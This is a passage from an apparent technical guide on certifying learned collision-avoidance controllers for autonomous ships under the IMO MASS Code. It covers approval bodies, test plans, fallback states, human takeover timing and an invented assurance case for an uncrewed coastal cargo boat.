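For encounters with real ships, the team can simulate each field run twice. In the first simulation, the target ship repeats its recorded track, so the shortfall mainly reflects errors in modelling own ship, its sensors and the weather. In the second, the simulator controls the target ship as usual, so the shortfall also includes differences between simulated and real crews. If the second shortfall is much larger than the first, a better hull model will not help much, and the team should improve its simulated traffic.

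## Approval and certification

A developer who has tested a controller in simulation and on the water still needs permission to use it on a working vessel. Several bodies share that decision, and the MASS Code now sets out a procedure for larger cargo ships.

### Who approves what

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a state, whose maritime administration is responsible for the ship's safety certificates. Classification societies such as DNV and ABS check ships against their own technical rules.

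| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Flag state | Agrees the evaluation criteria, approves the design and issues the certificate |
| Classification society | Checks the ship against its own rules, and may survey it and issue the certificate for the flag state |
| Coastal or port state | Sets any additional conditions for its own waters |
| Shipping company | Writes the operating and emergency procedures and makes sure that people follow them |

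The IMO resolution adopting the Code urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply with it. But it also allows each government to require further measures in its own jurisdiction, so a certificate from the flag state does not guarantee entry to every port. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which discusses the draft, treats coastal states' admission of these ships as a question of the law of the sea and notes that the committee responsible for the Code is a technical body.

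IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records uncertainty about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for testing. The final text gives this task to the "Administration", which in IMO's safety convention, SOLAS, means the flag state's government. A developer should still get the coastal state's agreement before testing a foreign-flagged ship in its waters.

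### Which vessels the Code covers

The Code has applied since 1 July 2026 and is voluntary, so its provisions say what "should" happen. It covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS. This generally means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight.)

| Vessel | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 320 m tanker on international voyages | Yes | Tankers count as cargo ships |
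| 17-ton boat in Cui and colleagues' sea trials | No | Too small |
| 36 kg catamaran in Batista and colleagues' trials | No | Too small |
| Autonomous passenger ferry | No | Not a cargo ship |
| Naval vessel | No | The Code excludes warships |

Even for a large cargo ship, the Code applies only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The technology must also support or replace the crew in functions they would otherwise perform, so a more advanced autopilot does not by itself bring a ship under the Code. The Code can apply to a single function, such as collision avoidance, on a ship with a full crew.

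The boats researchers have used to test learned controllers on the water are all too small to fall under the Code, so national law governs them. Countries can set different conditions, which means a permit from one may not satisfy another. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to vessels under 500 gross tonnage "as far as practicable". The Code's provisions on risk assessment, operating limits and fallback make sense for a vessel of any size, but a 36 kg catamaran cannot meet the expectation that a ship can accommodate people rescued from the water.

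### From first design to certificate

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap:

1. The applicant describes what the ship will do in a "concept of operations" and proposes the requirements it must meet.
2. The applicant assesses the risks, assigns each task to a person or a system, lists departures from existing rules and writes a test plan. The flag state then approves the preliminary design.
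3. The applicant carries out the tests and reports the results.
4. For final approval, the applicant links the results to the design documents and the test plan, and explains why the ship meets the requirements.
5. The ship enters service, subject to any operating conditions and to regular surveys.

The test plan has to cover system faults, fallback states, and incorrect or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. Testing order and timing is especially useful for learned controllers, because a policy may handle every correct position report but react badly when two arrive in the wrong order. Tests that vary only the positions would miss this.

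The Code recommends simulations or model tests before the first full-scale test, but adds that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". It does not specify how much full-scale testing is enough. Nobody can stage tens of thousands of encounters at sea, so a flag state that wants evidence about rare failures will have to rely mostly on simulation and use field trials to check the simulator.

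A ship can sail under a provisional certificate during these trials once its individual systems have passed their tests and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the trials to a stated period and area, and the ship needs extra safeguards. For a learned controller, an obvious safeguard is an officer on the bridge who can take over.

Classification societies offer more detailed procedures for some of this evidence. The ABS and DNV guidance on simulation models, described earlier, helps an assessor decide how far to trust the simulator. For software, the Code refers to the standard IEC 61508 and to UR E22, the International Association of Classification Societies' requirements for computer-based systems.

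Software development standards can help an assessor evaluate the program that reads the sensors and runs the network, but the network's behaviour also depends on its reward and training scenarios. The assessor should therefore ask for the reward, the training scenarios, the training code and the random seeds. The assessor should also ask for the results of rejected versions, which can show whether the developer used the test results to choose the policy.

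### Risks and independent safeguards

The risk assessment has to consider three kinds of failure:

- Random failures, such as a broken radar cable.
- Systematic failures, which result from inadequate work processes. An example is a policy trained without a thruster delay because nobody measured it.
- Systemic failures, which can result from interactions between parts that each work as intended. For example, a policy might order a starboard turn while a safety filter, trying to make the smallest change, repeatedly cancels it.

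Safeguards should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers for higher risks. The assessment must also include events that affect several systems at once. For example, a learned policy and its safety filter may use the same radar tracks and so miss the same small boat.

### The operating envelope and the fallback state

The Code distinguishes the operational envelope of the whole ship from the "operational design domain" of each system, meaning the conditions in which that system works as intended. Suppose a learned policy is approved for encounters with up to three ships, and a fourth appears. The policy is outside its domain, but the ship may stay within its envelope if a remote operator can take over the steering. If no one can, the ship must enter a fallback state.

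Each system should detect whether it is operating within its domain. Wind speed and the number of ships nearby are easy to check, but an unusual encounter is much harder to recognize. For example, a policy that was never trained on a tug towing a barge on a long line could treat them as two separate ships with a gap between them. The developer therefore has to define the domain in terms the vessel can measure, and test whether the policy is reliable throughout it.

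The applicant must define each fallback state in advance and be able to test it. The ship must notify its crew and remote operators when it enters one, and the fallback must not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need several independent fallbacks. If it cannot remain in any of them, a contingency plan applies.

Stopping can be an unsafe fallback. A ship that stops in the middle of a crossing may end up in the path of the vessel it was avoiding, and without power it drifts with the current. A simpler controller or a human operator may have to complete the avoidance manoeuvre before the ship stops.

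### Human control

Under the Code, one human master is responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work ashore in a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators must "always be able and prepared to take over" the autonomous functions. A certificate for autonomous navigation therefore does not allow the controller to run unsupervised.

In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, writes that the focus is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Cui and colleagues' learned collision-avoidance controller also had a qualified operator on board during its sea trials, so those trials set no precedent for unattended use.

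A certificate alone may not show whether a flag state has approved a learned controller, because the attached record has no separate entry for machine learning. The record lists each autonomous function, the system that performs it and who supervises it. Anyone who cites such an approval as a precedent should also provide the system description and the conditions on the system's use.

The override must be simple, work independently of the system it replaces and give the operator control immediately. The operator also needs "ample time" to understand the situation. For example, a boat travelling at 5 m/s and a ferry travelling at 10 m/s approach each other head-on at 15 m/s. If the operator needs 45 seconds to understand the situation and the boat needs 40 seconds to get clear, the operator must receive the alert when the ferry is at least 1,275 m away.

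If the ferry comes around a headland 900 m away, only 60 seconds remain, and the operator alone cannot prevent the collision, however quickly the override works. The developer then has to move the path away from the headland, slow the boat enough for the operator to intervene in time, or show that the controller is safe there without human help.

### Explaining and recording decisions

The Code's software principles require software to be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making. A strict reading would rule out most neural networks, since nobody can give a complete and understandable reason for every rudder command. But the same provision also describes staff who understand the technology, and methods, data sources and design procedures that others can audit. A developer could meet this more practical reading by documenting how it trained and tested the policy, where the policy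 fails and what limits the policy's actions.

A controller designed with a supervisor like Krasowski and Althoff's can also help the operator by reporting that own ship is the give-way vessel in a crossing and that only certain starboard turns are allowed. The operator then knows what kind of manoeuvre to expect, though not why the network chose a particular turn.

Ships must store their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. For a learned controller, the log should contain the observations, the policy's commands, any corrections by a filter and the exact version of the network. If the network has a memory, the log should also contain the network's internal state. Otherwise, an investigator who replays the last few seconds before a collision may get different commands from those the policy issued at the time.

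### Requirements for navigation

An autonomous navigation system must be able to avoid collisions and groundings in accordance with the COLREGs. Its actions must be timely, be based on an assessment of the risk and not lead to another situation with intolerable risk. A starboard turn that avoids one ship but puts the vessel on a collision course with another would therefore fail, so tests with a single target ship are not enough for busy waters.

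The system also has to follow the planned route within predefined limits and alert the master when it needs to deviate from the voyage plan. These limits need to be set carefully when one policy handles both path following and collision avoidance. If the limit is 50 m but the policy usually needs 300 m to give way, the master will receive alerts in almost every encounter and may start to ignore them. If the limit is 500 m everywhere, the vessel could run aground in a narrow channel without alerting the master. The developer should therefore set separate limits for each part of the route.

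### An assurance case for a coastal cargo boat

The following example is invented. An uncrewed 24 m boat carries goods at 5 m/s between a mainland harbour and an island 12 km away. A remote operator steers it in the two harbours and supervises a learned controller on the open stretch between them. The boat is too small for the Code, but the national authority has asked the developer to follow its structure.

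The claim is that the boat comes within 100 m of another vessel in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 when it operates under supervision and within its operating envelope. An encounter means that another vessel would pass within 500 m of the boat if both held course and speed.

The envelope is limited to daylight, visibility of at least 2 nautical miles, wind up to 10 m/s, waves up to 1 m and a cross-current up to 1 m/s. It allows at most three other vessels within 2 km and requires a working radio link. The path also stays far enough from headlands for the operator to take over in time.

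| Hazard | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The controller turns too late or to the wrong side | Random tests, a search for failures, and paired runs in the simulator and at sea | Traffic on the route resembles the tested traffic |
| The radar misses a small boat | Detection trials with wooden boats and kayaks in different waves | No vessel on the route is harder to detect |
| Wind or current pushes the boat off its path | Sea trials near the limits of the envelope | Sensors detect in time that conditions are getting worse |
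| Steering fails during a turn | Deliberate faults in open water | The backup steering does not fail at the same time |
| The radio link fails | Interruptions at many points on the route | The fallback needs no instructions from shore |
| The operator takes over too late | Timed takeovers in encounters that the controller handles badly | Operators remain attentive on quiet days |

Suppose the paired runs show that the controller alone would let another vessel within 100 m in at most 5% of encounters. In 300 simulated takeovers, the operators never fail, which supports a failure rate of about 1%. Taking both limits as the true rates, the combined rate is

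0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

This appears to meet the claim. But suppose that one in five of the controller's failures involves a small boat that the radar misses, and that the operator relies on the same radar. The operator cannot help in those cases, and the rate becomes

0.05 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.0104, or about 1 in 96.

At ten encounters a week, this means one dangerous approach about every ten weeks instead of one in almost four years. The independence of the safeguards therefore matters more here than a small improvement in either of them.

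The developer adds a camera that shows the operator nine out of ten boats the radar misses. The rate falls to about 1 in 670, which is still too high. If the controller's own failure rate is at most 3%, the combined rate is about 1 in 1,100, and the claim holds. Showing that the controller meets this 3% limit would take about 100 successful paired runs at sea instead of 59. The developer could also restrict the envelope, for instance by not sailing on summer weekends, when there are many small boats.

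Takeover tests have to start from situations in which the controller fails. If they start from ordinary encounters, they may show only that operators can handle easy cases.

The first fallback is to complete any avoidance manoeuvre with a simple rule-based controller, then hold position with the bow into the current until the operator regains control. This requires working engines. Without them, a current of 1 m/s would carry the boat 600 m in ten minutes, so the second fallback is an anchor that the boat can drop by itself. The route has to stay in water shallow enough for the anchor.

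### What to repeat after a change

The Code requires the applicant to re-evaluate the concept of operations after any change to the hardware, software or operation. If the concept of operations changes, the applicant must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag state may decide how much to repeat. Major modifications also require an additional survey, and they can include software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability.

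These provisions don't fit retraining well. A retrained policy can run on the same computer, perform the same task and require no change to the concept of operations, but behave differently in a crossing. Someone could argue that the system is as compatible, secure and stable as before, and so needs no new survey. The flag state can prevent this by approving only a specific network file, identified by its checksum, and requiring new approval if the file changes.

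For the coastal boat, the developer would have to repeat the following work.

| Change | Repeat | Usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | All tests of steering behaviour, the search for failures, paired runs, and takeovers from the new policy's failures | Hull measurements, radar trials, radio-link trials |
| New propeller | Thrust and delay measurements, simulator checks, paired runs | Radar trials, radio-link trials |
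| New radar software | Detection trials and tests of the complete system | Hull and thrust measurements |
| Night operation | Risk assessment, detection trials in the dark, timed takeovers at night | Hull and thrust measurements |
| Second boat for the same operator | Workload and takeover tests | Tests of the controller alone |

The last row follows an example in the Code, which notes that adding a ship to a remote operations centre may require a review of the original assumptions.

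A policy that continues to learn in service would need new approval after every update, so the developer should freeze its parameters before the final tests. Jiang and colleagues' adaptive policy avoids this problem because its network stays the same and only its estimate of the boat's dynamics changes. The tests still have to cover the range of estimates the policy may use.

### From a voluntary to a mandatory code

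In 2018, IMO committees began examining how existing rules could accommodate autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported a plan to adopt a voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028.

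The timetable has since slipped by four years. The IMO plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, 2026). At the May 2026 session, several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group agreed that the schedule was ambitious but kept it.

Before then, an "experience-building phase" is meant to collect evidence on how the voluntary Code works in practice. The working group had no time to discuss the framework for this phase in May. The committee deferred that discussion to its December 2026 session, along with work on a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository.

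### Goals without numbers

The Code's goal is the safety of a conventional ship, but it does not quantify that level of safety, so the applicant and the flag state have to agree on what it means for a particular vessel. The only numerical limit in the chapters on system design and software is the 30 days of data storage.

This flexibility has advantages for learned controllers. Because the Code is technology-neutral, a developer can use a neural network without first asking IMO to change a rule written for another kind of software. The criteria can also vary by route, because a river and an ocean crossing involve different risks. Delegations at the May session warned against creating unintended barriers while technology and experience are still developing.

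A numerical limit adopted too early could also be based on the wrong measure. Collision rates can differ widely between two anchorages, as they did in Pham and colleagues' tests, so a limit would mean little unless the rule also specified the traffic, the definition of a collision and the quality of the simulator.

Two flag states can approve similar ships on very different evidence. One might accept 300 simulated encounters without a collision, while the other requires 30,000. Shipowners can choose their flag, so a demanding administration may lose business to a more lenient one. The developer knows far more about the controller than the examiner does. Delegations noted that many developing countries have limited technical expertise for overseeing such ships. These countries would find it especially hard to challenge a weak test plan.

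Goal-based rules seem suitable for deciding how a learned controller may be built, but too vague for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. Common definitions would help even before IMO can agree on a limit. For example, if two operators each report two near misses in a year, but one ship had 200 encounters and the other 20,000, their near-miss rates differ by a factor of 100. Regulators can see this difference only if both operators also report the number of encounters.

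The reporting template could require that number, the closest distances, and every human takeover. If the template omitted takeovers, a controller that often needed them would have the same record as one that never did. Researchers could calculate the same distances for conventional ships from AIS data, which would begin to show how safe people can expect those ships to be.
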